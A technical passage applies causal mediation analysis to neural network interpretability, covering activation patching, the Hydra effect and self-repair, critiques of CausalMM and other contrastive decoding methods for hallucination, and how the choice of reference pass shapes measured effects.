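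## Which assumptions of mediation analysis a neural network meets

Dividing Maria's lost sleep into direct and indirect effects required two bedtimes that nobody can observe, so the example used invented values. Researchers who study real people have to estimate such values from other people or other evenings, which works only under certain assumptions. A neural network satisfies most of these assumptions or makes them unnecessary. The remaining assumptions concern the interventions and what the parts of a network stand for.

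### What mediation analysis assumes about people

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, proved that researchers can estimate average mediation effects from data if a condition called sequential ignorability holds. Let $X$ be the treatment, $M$ the mediator, $Y$ the outcome, and $C$ what is known about each person before the treatment. The condition is

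$$\{Y_{x',m},\,M_x\}\perp X \mid C \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_{x',m}\perp M_x \mid X=x,\,C$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

The left half is the assumption that, among people with the same background, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond to it. Random assignment guarantees this. The right half is the same assumption about the mediator, and randomly assigning coffee doesn't guarantee it. Maria may put on a film mostly when she is restless, and restlessness would keep her up anyway. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Confounders* (2021) calls this a strong assumption because observational studies usually can't rule out such hidden causes.

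Randomizing the film too would not solve the problem. The trial would then show how people sleep under each combination of coffee and film, but it would no longer show whether they would have chosen to watch the film, and natural effects depend on that choice. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) therefore notes, following Robins and Richardson, that no experiment can enforce the right half of the condition.

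The data must also contain every value of the mediator under each treatment, a requirement called overlap. Maria's data don't meet this requirement because she watches the film only after coffee.

The most disputed assumption is hidden in the subscripts. The outcome carries $x'$ and the mediator carries $x$, so the condition relates what would happen with coffee to what the same person would do without it. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) writes this cross-world independence as $Y_{x,m}\perp M_{x'}$ and calls it untestable. With it, researchers can combine two separate experiments:

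$$E[Y_{1,M_0}] = \sum_m E[Y_{1,m}]\,P(M_0=m)$$

An invented example shows how the formula can fail. In one trial, nobody drinks coffee and half the people choose to watch a film. In another, everybody drinks coffee and the researcher decides who watches. Without a film, everyone who drinks coffee loses 20 minutes of sleep. With a film, half of them lose 100 minutes and the other half lose 20, an average of 60. The formula gives $\tfrac12\times60+\tfrac12\times20=40$ minutes. But the true value is 60 if the people who choose films without coffee are the ones who lose 100 minutes, and 20 if they are the ones who lose 20. The two trials would produce identical data in all these cases.

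*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a practical example in which cross-world independence fails even though the treatment affects no confounder of the mediator and the outcome. Researchers can instead report a range, here 20 to 60 minutes. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) derives such ranges without assuming cross-world independence. Imai and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion.

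### How caching and replacing activations helps

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes researchers who study neural networks as being in almost the opposite position. They know the causal model down to individual parameters, can read every variable, and can carry out any number of interventions. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of language models, treats a network's computation graph as its full causal graph by definition.

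The researcher writes the input, so the treatment is not confounded. Rocchetti and Ferrara (2024), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Large Language Models*, point out that mediation analysis still assumes independent error terms, which stand for omitted causes. A forward pass has no omitted causes, since the input and the weights determine every activation. Randomness enters only later, if the decoder samples the next token.

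The remaining difficulty is $Y_{1,M_0}$, the outcome that belongs to two worlds at once. Rocchetti and Ferrara show how to obtain it for the sentence "The accountant said that". The treatment changes "accountant" to "man", and the mediator is an MLP, a block of the network that transforms each token's vector separately. If the outcome is the margin of "he" over "she", the procedure is:

1. Run the original sentence. Store the MLP's output, $M_0$, and the margin, $Y_{0,M_0}$.
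2. Run the altered sentence. Store $M_1$ and $Y_{1,M_1}$.
3. Run the altered sentence again, overwriting the MLP's output with $M_0$. The margin is now $Y_{1,M_0}$.
4. Run the original sentence with $M_1$ in place of the MLP's output. This gives $Y_{0,M_1}$.

These runs give all four terms in the definitions of the direct and indirect effects for this one sentence, without averaging. A researcher who could do the same with people would know which film each person would choose without coffee and how that film would affect them after coffee, and could then find the true value in the invented trials by counting.

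| Assumption | In a study of people | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden cause of treatment and outcome | Random assignment ensures it | The researcher sets the input |
| No hidden cause of mediator and outcome | No experiment can enforce it | The researcher overwrites the mediator |
| Cross-world independence | Untestable | Unnecessary, because the same input runs under both conditions |
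| Overlap | The data must contain each combination | Any combination will run, but the result may be abnormal |
| The treatment is one well-defined thing | Needs an argument | Needs an argument |
| The named variable matches something real | Needs an argument | Needs an argument |
| Blocking one path leaves the others unchanged | Often doubtful | Testable, and often false |

Ordinary contrastive decoding doesn't paste activations from one run into another, so calling its contrast a total effect requires little more than control over the input. The assumptions in the lower half of the table matter when a paper claims that the contrast is the effect of "visual content", or that the contrast removes one causal path and keeps another.

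### What an intervention changes, and where

An example from Rocchetti and Ferrara shows how easily one treatment becomes several. To study a model's idea of leadership, they propose rewriting a sentence about a leader who commanded his team with firmness and strict policies. The rewrite makes the pronoun gender-neutral, the tone gentler and the policies flexible. The difference between the two runs is a valid total effect of the rewriting, but nobody can tell from it how much the pronoun contributed.

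A researcher who changes only a single component still has to choose its new value. According to Mueller and colleagues, common choices are the component's value on another input, a constant such as zero, and the original value plus noise. They regard these as distinct operations that reveal different components as important. Likewise, reference passes with a blurred picture, a black picture and no picture are different treatments, each with its own total effect.

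A researcher can combine any treatment with any mediator value, but a form of the overlap problem remains because the network may never have produced that combination during training. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that replacing activations can put a model into states that no input would produce, where its behaviour is erratic. The measured effect is still real, but it is weaker evidence about how the model works on ordinary inputs.

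Naming the mediator is harder still. Niu and colleagues could put "multi-modal knowledge" in their graph because they built a branch for it, whereas a general model has no part with that label. Mueller and colleagues compare the candidates:

| Possible mediator | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| A whole layer or block | Few to search through | Hard to interpret |
| A neuron or attention head | Separate and countable | Often has no clear meaning |
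| A direction that combines many neurons | Often interpretable, allows precise control | Usually requires extra training, and may not be faithful to the original model |

They judge a mediator by whether it uses little of the network, holds across many inputs, explains only the behaviour in question, and is faithful to the original model. They exclude the entire network as a mediator because it would explain everything trivially. This is a reason to be wary of justifying the name "total indirect effect" by treating the whole network as the mediator.

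### The Hydra effect

The last assumption in the table is that blocking one path leaves the others unchanged. McGrath and colleagues tested something close to this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

A transformer alternates MLP layers with attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the vocabulary head converts the final total into logits. The researchers could therefore approximate a layer's direct effect by passing its output through the vocabulary head and measuring how much it added to the leading token's logit. To measure the total effect, they ablated the layer by replacing its output with its output on an unrelated prompt, recomputed all later layers, and measured the change in that logit.

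Ablating a layer should lower the leading token's logit by at least as much as the layer's direct contribution, because it may also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 in one example, attention layer 20 contributed more than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading token's logit also lowered it less after the ablation.

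A small model from the paper shows how a total effect can be zero. Let $u$ be the input and $x$ a component that normally copies it. The output is $x+b$, where the backup $b$ is $0$ when $x=u$ and $u$ otherwise. With $x$ intact, the output is $u+0$. If a researcher sets $x$ to zero, the output is $0+u$, which is the same. The total effect of $x$ is therefore zero, even though $x$ supplies the entire output in the intact system.

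In the language model, the compensation was only partial, restoring about 70% of the lost logit when a middle layer was ablated. If such a layer contributes 1.0 directly, ablating it lowers the logit by about 0.3. Both numbers are correct, but treating 0.3 as the layer's contribution to the original answer understates it by a factor of about three. To recover the 1.0 by intervention, one has to freeze the later layers at their original values, which requires access to the model's internals.

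Contrastive decoding lets the whole network respond in the reference pass, so it can have the same problem. Suppose a model reads "green" off a photograph of green bananas, but would infer "green" from the word "unripe" in the question if the photograph were missing. The contrast for "green" would be close to zero even though the photograph produced the answer. McGrath and colleagues did not study images, so their work doesn't show how often this happens in vision-language models.

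### Whether later layers react or were already opposed

Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair, and they disagree about what causes it. McGrath and colleagues ruled out dropout, the random disabling of parts of a model during training, as the cause because their model was trained without it.

Some of the compensation comes from components that were suppressing the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) tested GPT-2 Small on sentences that must be completed with the right person's name. When the researchers ablated three attention heads that copy the name into the answer, two heads that normally suppress a predicted token accounted for 39% of the compensation. Other heads took over the copying by a different mechanism.

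Rushing and Nanda went beyond such narrow tasks by ablating single attention heads in several families of models on text like that in the training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied widely from token to token. In some cases it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

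Part of this needs no response from any later layer. Before the vocabulary head, the network divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains is scaled up. For a head with nothing but this normalisation after it, the change in the logit is

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

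where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take an invented logit of 15, a head that contributes 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02. The formula gives $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Setting a head's output to zero distorts the scale more than replacing it with the output from another text.

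They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers changed the activation of this core in steps instead of simply deleting it. The steps ran from its normal value ($\lambda=1$), through a neutral midpoint ($\lambda=0$), to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer ($\lambda=-1$). At each step, they used a second intervention to measure how much a later component $r$ contributed to the verdict.

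If the later component were a backup, its contribution should stay flat until the damage reached some threshold and then rise. It followed a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

The researchers tested 81 components, and 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, which means the component opposes the core. One in Qwen2.5-7B went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. On this account, the component also opposes the core in the intact model, and ablation only removes the core's effect on it. The lines also predicted intermediate doses that the researchers had held out, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

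This is good evidence that some apparent repair is a fixed opposition, but it comes from one task and one answer token. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response here, a much smaller share than Rushing and Nanda found for single heads, so the mix of causes may depend on the component and the intervention. Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations in a vision model with random disturbances of the same size in the same place, and found that the compensation depended on what the block had computed.

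Whether a later component reacts to the ablation or was already opposed matters little for separating the paths, because its contribution changes in both cases. The experiments by Ahmad and colleagues offer a partial remedy, since a researcher who has measured $\gamma_r$ can predict the change. They also show that "switching off" a component is not one fixed operation. Setting it to zero may be a mild intervention on one prompt and an extreme one on another, depending on where zero falls between the component's two natural values.

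### CausalMM and priors stored in the weights

In *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) developed CausalMM, a decoding method that intervenes on the network's attention maps. An attention map is the set of numbers that determines how much each part of the input contributes when an attention layer combines information. They argue that priors in the weights are a confounder because they affect both the attention maps and the answer.

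The method first runs the model normally to get the logits $\ell$. It then runs it with altered attention in the part that processes the image, which gives $\ell_v$, and with altered attention in the language model, which gives $\ell_t$. The altered maps may be random, uniform, reversed or, for the image, shuffled. The final score is

$$\ell+\gamma\,[(\ell-\ell_v)+(\ell-\ell_t)]$$

With only one of the two differences, this is the contrastive decoding formula with strength $\gamma$, and the treatment is the attention map. (The printed formula also includes a threshold, apparently meant as a plausibility constraint, but as written it shifts every token's score equally and so has no effect.)

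Zhou and colleagues tested the method on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. For absent objects, the questions name random ones, common ones, or ones that often occur with what the picture does show. These are average accuracies for the older model LLaVA-1.5 across three image collections:

| Accuracy on POPE (%) | Random | Common | Often co-occurring |
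|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.7 | 79.7 | 76.0 |
| Noised-image contrast (Leng and colleagues) | 86.1 | 81.5 | 77.8 |
| AGLA, a competing method | 88.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| CausalMM, both interventions | 88.8 | 85.1 | 80.4 |

CausalMM gains four to five points over ordinary sampling and does better than contrasting with a noised image, but it is no better overall than AGLA. On longer answers graded by GPT-4o, the overall score rose only from 84.7 to 85.0. Random attention worked best as the reference. The paper attributes this to random attention being close to average attention, and links it to the average causal effect. However, an average causal effect is an average of effects over cases, and using a reference that resembles an average attention map doesn't provide that.

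The theoretical justification is back-door adjustment, a standard way to remove confounding. For attention $a$, output $o$ and priors $m$, the paper's formula is

$$P(o\mid do(a))=\sum_m P(o\mid a,m)\,P(m)$$

The sum runs over the different values that the priors could take. In a trained model the weights have a single value, $m_0$, with probability 1, so the formula reduces to

$$P(o\mid do(a))=P(o\mid a,m_0)$$

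The adjustment therefore does nothing, and the algorithm has no step for it. It is also unnecessary, because the researcher overwrites the attention map, so the priors no longer affect the attention. Confounding arises only when a common cause determines who gets the treatment.

Something can confound a comparison only if it varies between the cases compared. Weights could confound a study of many models, because models that attend less to images might also have stronger language priors for unrelated reasons. Within one model, the weights are fixed, but the image and the question vary, and both influence attention and the answer. CausalMM avoids this confounding by using the same image and question in every pass, as other forms of contrastive decoding do.

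Fixed weights can still bias an answer, but removing a bias is a different task from adjusting for a confounder. Suppose that the margin of one answer over another is $g(a)+h$, where $h$ is what the weights contribute whatever the attention. With a random map $a'$, the contrast is $g(a)-g(a')$ and the corrected margin is

$$g(a)+h+\gamma\,[g(a)-g(a')]$$

The bias $h$ remains in full, although it is smaller relative to the amplified effect of attention. If the priors also bias the normal attention map, as the paper assumes in its graph, the method amplifies that part of the bias.

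The combined score also doesn't match the effect that the paper defines. The definition has both attention maps altered in the same run, whereas the algorithm adds the effects from two separate runs. If a margin of 2.0 falls to 1.0 when either map is random and to 0.6 when both are, the joint effect is 1.4, but the algorithm adds two effects of 1.0 to get 2.0. CausalMM does compute real total effects of replacing attention maps, and its accuracy gains are evidence that these effects are useful for decoding, but they aren't evidence for the back-door argument.

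### Direct effects on representations and in training

Other researchers have tried to use the natural direct effect itself. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, attribute hallucination to direct influences of the image or the text that bypass the fusion of the two. For text $t$, image $v$, altered image $v_*$ and fused information $F$, they define the direct effect of the image as

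$$Y(t,v,F(t,v))-Y(t,v_*,F(t,v_*))$$

But $F$ changes along with the image, so this is the total effect. A natural direct effect would keep $F(t,v_*)$ in both terms.

The method masks parts of 50 sample images at random and records how the masking shifts the model's internal vectors. It extracts one main direction from these shifts by principal component analysis. It obtains a text direction from pairs of correct and hallucinated captions, and another from the difference between a black image and no image. At test time, it adds fixed multiples of these directions to the vectors in every layer, using the same directions for every picture. It calculates the directions without using any answer, so they are not effects on the answer.

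The method nevertheless raised LLaVA-1.5's POPE score from 83.5% to 89.1% with random objects and from 76.0% to 81.7% with co-occurring ones. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions about pictures, hallucinated answers fell from 65% to 46%. The average score there was 2.45 with 25 sample images, 2.82 with 50 and 2.58 with 100. An estimate of a fixed causal quantity should stabilize as the sample grows, though with so few test questions the differences may be noise. The experiments support the method as a way to steer a model, but they don't show that it removed a direct path.

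*See or Guess* comes closer to the definition. It treats the words already written as the mediator between the picture and the next word of a caption. An experimenter can set this mediator directly because it is text in the model's input. *See or Guess* covers an object, say a black poodle, with a black box and has the model caption the altered picture. It then feeds the opening words of that caption to the model with the original picture, and again with the altered one. The difference in the log-probability of "black poodle" is a natural direct effect, since only the picture differs.

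The researchers add a term to the training objective that rewards a large direct effect, so that the model becomes less likely to mention the poodle when it is covered. A second version rewards the total effect, which pairs each picture with its own opening words.

| Captions that mention the covered object (%) | Flickr30k | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP, a captioning model | 12.1 | 33.7 |
| Trained with the total effect | 10.2 | 31.1 |
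| Trained with the natural direct effect | 9.5 | 30.4 |

The direct effect also did slightly better with the two other captioning models in the study, and caption quality on ordinary pictures stayed about the same. The direct effect may have done better because the total-effect version compares two terms that differ in more than the picture. It scores the phrase at its own place in the original caption but averages over all positions in the other caption.

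The improvements are modest, and part of them may come from learning how to respond to black boxes, since most of the tests cover objects with the same kind of black box as in training. The paper also shows a few pictures in which an image generator replaced the object with something else. For these, the trained models described what was there, while the original model sometimes reported a person who wasn't in the picture.

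## What the second forward pass changes

A blurred photograph, a black one and a missing one are different treatments. An evening without coffee is similarly ambiguous, because Maria could drink nothing or decaf. Comparing coffee with nothing gives the combined effect of the caffeine and a warm drink at nine o'clock, whereas comparing it with decaf comes closer to the effect of the caffeine alone.

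In contrastive decoding, the choice of reference pass raises the same question. Let $Y(x)$ be the margin when the model receives input $x$, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be two possible reference inputs. The two contrasts then differ by

$$[Y(x)-Y(r_1)]-[Y(x)-Y(r_2)]=Y(r_2)-Y(r_1)$$

Subtracting one contrast from the other cancels the main pass, so the gap between them depends only on the two reference inputs. Suppose a model is asked how many World Cups Argentina has won and is given a document that lists three. In this invented example, the margin of "three" over "two" is −0.5 with the document, −3.0 with the question alone and −2.0 with an unrelated document. The contrast is 2.5 when the reference is the question alone and 1.5 when it includes the unrelated document. The difference of 1.0 is the effect of having an unrelated document in the prompt.

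Papers often treat such references as interchangeable. *MAD* (2026), for example, lists noise, masking and removal as ways to make the same kind of degraded image. The table shows what else each one changes besides the intended treatment.

| Reference pass | What else changes | What the difference compares |
|---|---|---|
| Input deleted | Length, the position of later tokens and often the instruction | Answering with this input and answering without any |
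| Another example's input | Topic, names and all other details | This input and that particular one |
| Noise added | How familiar the input is to the model | A clean input and a damaged one |
| Opposite instruction | Wording, and sometimes an assigned role | Two instructions, with the same input present |
| Attention masked | The attention that the remaining tokens receive | Having access to certain tokens and not having it, from the masked layer onwards |

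### Deleting a passage or exchanging it

Context-aware decoding, the method of Shi and colleagues, subtracts the output of a forward pass run without the document. An instruction to use the document makes no sense in that pass, so researchers usually change the instruction too. For example, *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Monti and colleagues, 2024) replaces "Answer the question based on the context below" with "Answer the following question". The contrast then gives the joint effect of the document and the instruction to use it.

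Deletion also moves every later token to an earlier position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves deletions out of its experiments that swap activations between runs, because the two runs no longer match position by position. This mismatch makes it harder to trace where in the network the difference arises, but the total effect is still valid because it needs only the scores for the next token.

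Without a passage, the model has to answer from memory or guess. If its memory agrees with the passage, context-aware decoding can cause the "obvious blindness" that Chang and colleagues described, in which a rival answer that appears only because of the passage overtakes the correct one. In *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that context-aware decoding raised Llama2-7B's share of correct answers from 42.5% to 57.9% when the passage did not match the model's memory, but lowered it from 90.9% to 79.5% when it did. Llama3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

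Zhao, Monti and colleagues replaced the missing passage with an irrelevant one. With $z$ for the scores from the question alone, $z^+$ for those with the relevant passage and $z^-$ for those with the irrelevant passage, their rule is

$$z+\alpha(z^+-z^-)$$

The bracket estimates the effect of this passage compared with another, so whatever both passages do to the scores cancels. However, the rule adds the bracket to the question-only scores and not to the scores of the main pass. At $\alpha=1$, which they use in their fixed-strength experiments, the expression can be rearranged as

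$$z^+-(z^--z)$$

This is ordinary decoding with the passage, minus the effect of an irrelevant passage, so it doesn't amplify the effect of the relevant one. With the World Cup numbers, the margin falls from −0.5 to −1.5, whereas adding the same bracket to the main pass would raise it to 1.0. Two methods can therefore measure the same effect but shift the answer in opposite directions.

The rule mostly helped in their tests. With Llama 2 70B, the share of answers that matched exactly rose from 56.1% to 58.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 76.1% to 81.7% on TriviaQA. Their implementation of context-aware decoding scored 47.5% and 31.4% respectively. The drop on TriviaQA fits the idea that deletion penalises what the model already knows, since the model scored 79.7% without any passage. But the drop is far larger than the losses other researchers report, so implementation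 details may also have contributed.

The choice of irrelevant passage also mattered. On Natural Questions, the passage least similar to the relevant one gave 58.9%, a fixed uninformative text 58.0%, the same text with its words shuffled 57.2%, and a randomly chosen passage 56.7%. With the random passage, most of the improvement over ordinary decoding disappeared.

The same idea works for pictures. *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the scores the model gives when shown a different photograph, chosen to be as dissimilar as possible. On the POPE questions about randomly chosen objects, LLaVA-1.5 reached 87.9% accuracy with this method, compared with 85.3% when the contrast was a noised image and 83.5% with no contrast. When the absent objects were ones that often occur with those in the picture, the three figures were much closer, at 78.6%, 77.3%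 and 77.0%.

The justification for the method uses sets. If the plausible tokens are $V\cup T$ for one picture and $V'\cup T$ for the other, where $T$ contains the tokens that the wording favours, then removing the second set from the first leaves $V$, provided the pictures have nothing in common. This assumes that the language prior is the same for every picture. It also treats tokens as either present or absent, while the decoder subtracts scores. If both pictures contain a chair, the subtraction reduces the support for "chair" even though the chair is there.

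### Noise and realistic replacements

Researchers have compared noise with realistic replacements more carefully in activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested two ways of corrupting the prompt. For "The Eiffel Tower is in", one method added random noise to the vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's token vectors. The other replaced the phrase with "The Colosseum".

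The experiment used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored the original activations in GPT-2 XL a few layers at a time. With noise, restoring the MLP layers around layer 16 had by far the largest effect, which suggested that the model recalls facts there. Across different settings, this peak was two to five times as high as the peak with realistic replacements. The model and the facts were the same in both conditions, so the apparent location of a fact depended partly on the reference condition.

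A second task may help explain why. GPT-2 small should continue "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head in the first layer normally helps by signalling that "John" has appeared twice. With noise, two of the three measures implied that this head made the answer worse. Its normal behaviour had largely disappeared, probably because it reads the noisy vectors directly. With a realistic replacement instead of noise, the heads that copy a name into the answer worked as usual but attended to the other name.

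Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks the realistic replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacement because it gives the model a familiar kind of input. In contrastive decoding, a noised image can therefore change the answer both by hiding the object and by disturbing how the model processes what remains visible.

Setting a component to zero has a similar problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Besides the options Mueller and colleagues list, researchers replace the component's output with its average or, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), with a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. Counterfactual VQA also needed a constant to stand in for a missing input, and its accuracy depended heavily on the choice.

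Natural values can also combine into an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate this with a circle in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose a model's normal states are points no more than 1 from the centre, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. An unnatural state is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs never use.

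Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They planted extra pathways in four language models and ensured that these stayed inactive on every test prompt. Many interventions then produced the expected answer only through a planted pathway. On a pronoun task, common measures of how far an altered state lies from normal states did worse than chance at identifying these cases. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on detectably abnormal activity, but the share was about 30% for one search method on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. This risk is greatest for reference passes that edit the network's internals. When the reference pass instead uses an ordinary photograph or passage, the model computes every internal value itself.

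The direction of patching also matters. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that copying clean activations into a corrupted run is not symmetric with copying corrupted activations into a clean run. In the notation of mediation analysis, the first gives $Y_{0,M_1}-Y_{0,M_0}$, the natural indirect effect, while the second removes $Y_{1,M_1}-Y_{1,M_0}$, the total indirect effect. The two effects differ by the interaction, which tends to grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, according to earlier work that Liu and Chen cite. An extreme reference therefore makes it harder to assign an effect to one component.

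### Opposite instructions and masked attention

The second pass can keep the passage or picture and reverse the instruction. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) contrast an instruction to answer faithfully from the context with one to answer from the model's own knowledge. They gave models false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of the United States, and tracked the first token at which the context's answer differs from the memorised one. The faithful instruction made the context's answer more likely and left the memorised answer about the same or slightly less likely. The opposite instruction made the memorised answer more likely and hardly affected the context's answer.

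Neither prompt is neutral, so their difference is the sum of two effects. If $P$ is the faithful instruction, $N$ the opposite one and $0$ no special instruction, then

$$Y(P)-Y(N)=[Y(P)-Y(0)]+[Y(0)-Y(N)]$$

A large contrast could come mainly from the faithful instruction making the model attend to the context or from the opposite instruction making it ignore the context. Only a third pass can separate these two effects. The contrast also depends on the model following the instruction.

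Masking attention keeps the input's length and the tokens' positions the same. But a token's attention weights add up to 1, so blocking some tokens in the reference pass gives the rest more weight. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a mask blocks the first before the weights are normalised, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

Some methods try to alter only the parts of the input that matter. *Instruction-Aligned Visual Attention for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) masks the parts of the image that are relevant to the instruction. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) removes the regions that receive high attention in every layer. It argues that disturbing the whole image would also erase useful priors. *MACD* applies the idea to video and alters the objects that seem most responsible for a model's hallucinations, because random disturbances are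 hard to control. These edits make the treatment narrower, but they use the model's own attention or feedback to decide what counts as evidence, so they remove the wrong content if the model attended to the wrong place.

The layer at which the mask begins also matters. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which removes visual cues at different depths, reports that image classifiers keep using the cues after they are removed. By then, earlier layers have copied the information elsewhere. A mask that starts late therefore measures the effect of continued access to the image and can miss most of what the model took from it.

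Chen and colleagues compared four kinds of reference pass under identical conditions. They showed models 2,000 photographs, each with a question that offered five objects, and read the scores of all five at the same position. The table gives the share of single-answer questions in which the contrast favoured the object in the photograph over the average of the wrong ones. SID and AvisC alter the model's visual information according to relevance or attention.

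| Contrast favours the true object (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noised image | 41.6 | 60.8 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6 | 83.3 | 42.4 | 5.6 |
| SID | 74.7 | 97.0 | 75.1 | 88.3 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 92.0 |

In three of the four models, noise favoured the wrong objects more often than the right one. The misleading instruction worked well for LLaVA but almost always backfired with the larger InstructBLIP, so the same instruction can be a different treatment in different models. These models are old, and the ranking may not hold for current ones. But the results show that the choice of reference pass can determine whether the contrast moves the answer towards what the picture shows or away from it.

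AvisC's contrasts also show that only a small part of a large difference may affect the choice between answers. In the questions AvisC corrected on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the contrast was 17.4 for the true object and 16.2 for the strongest wrong one, so the two shared nearly all of the change and differed by only 1.3.

### Replacing one part of a prompt at a time

The reference passes described so far often change several things at once. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, measured what each change contributes. They split a prompt for answering questions about a passage into four parts: a directive ("Answer the question using the passage"), a sentence about the format of the answer, the passage and the question. They made two reference prompts, each of which differs from the full prompt in one part. One replaces the directive with "Answer the question using your own knowledge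 and ignore the passage", and the other replaces the passage with one from another example.

The experiment tested six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, on 200 questions. Each question came once with its original passage and once with a passage that replaced the correct answer with a different name or other entity. In one altered passage, Paige O'Hara replaces Gwendoline Christie as the actor who plays Captain Phasma in Star Wars.

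The researchers let each model answer from the full prompt, then measured how much less likely the same tokens became when they replaced either the passage or the directive. They report the drop in nats, the natural-logarithm units also used for margins. Replacing the passage lowered the log-probability by several nats per token, while replacing the directive lowered it by a fraction of a nat. The median ratio of the first drop to the second across models was 22.

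An average over all tokens includes many that follow automatically from the words before them. Lee and colleagues therefore also scored two complete answers, the one in the altered passage and the memorised one, and measured the change in the log-odds between them. Here the directive counts for more:

| Drop in log-odds of the passage's answer over the memorised one (nats) | Directive replaced | Passage replaced | Both replaced | Question alone |
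|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.2 | 36.2 | 38.3 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4 | 41.3 | 45.1 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 16.5 | 22.4 | 23.5 |
| Median of six models | 4.5 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 41.9 |

Across the models, the passage moved this decision a median of 7.3 times as far as the instruction did. Replacing only the passage produced a median of 85% of the drop seen when the prompt contained only the question. Context-aware decoding therefore mostly measures the effect of the passage, although it also changes the instruction.

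The directive had a larger effect when the passage contradicted the model's memory, because when the two agree, it makes little difference which one the model follows. The directive's median effect on the likelihood of the sampled tokens fell from 0.37 nats with the altered passages to 0.15 with the original ones, a drop of 59%. The effect of the passage fell by 31%.

The effects of replacing the passage and the directive separately don't always sum to the effect of replacing both. Replacing both lowered the log-probability of the sampled tokens by a median of 0.77 times the sum of the two separate drops. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, the joint drop was smaller than the drop for the passage alone. Lee and colleagues explain that an instruction to ignore the passage changes little when the passage is already irrelevant, but that would make the two drops about equal. For Qwen3-4B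 on the altered passages, replacing the directive lowered the log-probability by 0.35 nats when the right passage was present and raised it by about 2 nats when the wrong passage was already in place. This is probably because telling the model to use an irrelevant passage is harmful, and the opposite directive lets it return to what it would have said otherwise.

For the log-odds between the two answers, by contrast, the drops from making each replacement separately nearly add up to the drop from making them together, as the table shows. So the same replacements can interact strongly on one outcome measure and hardly at all on another.

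### Two contrasts with separate strengths

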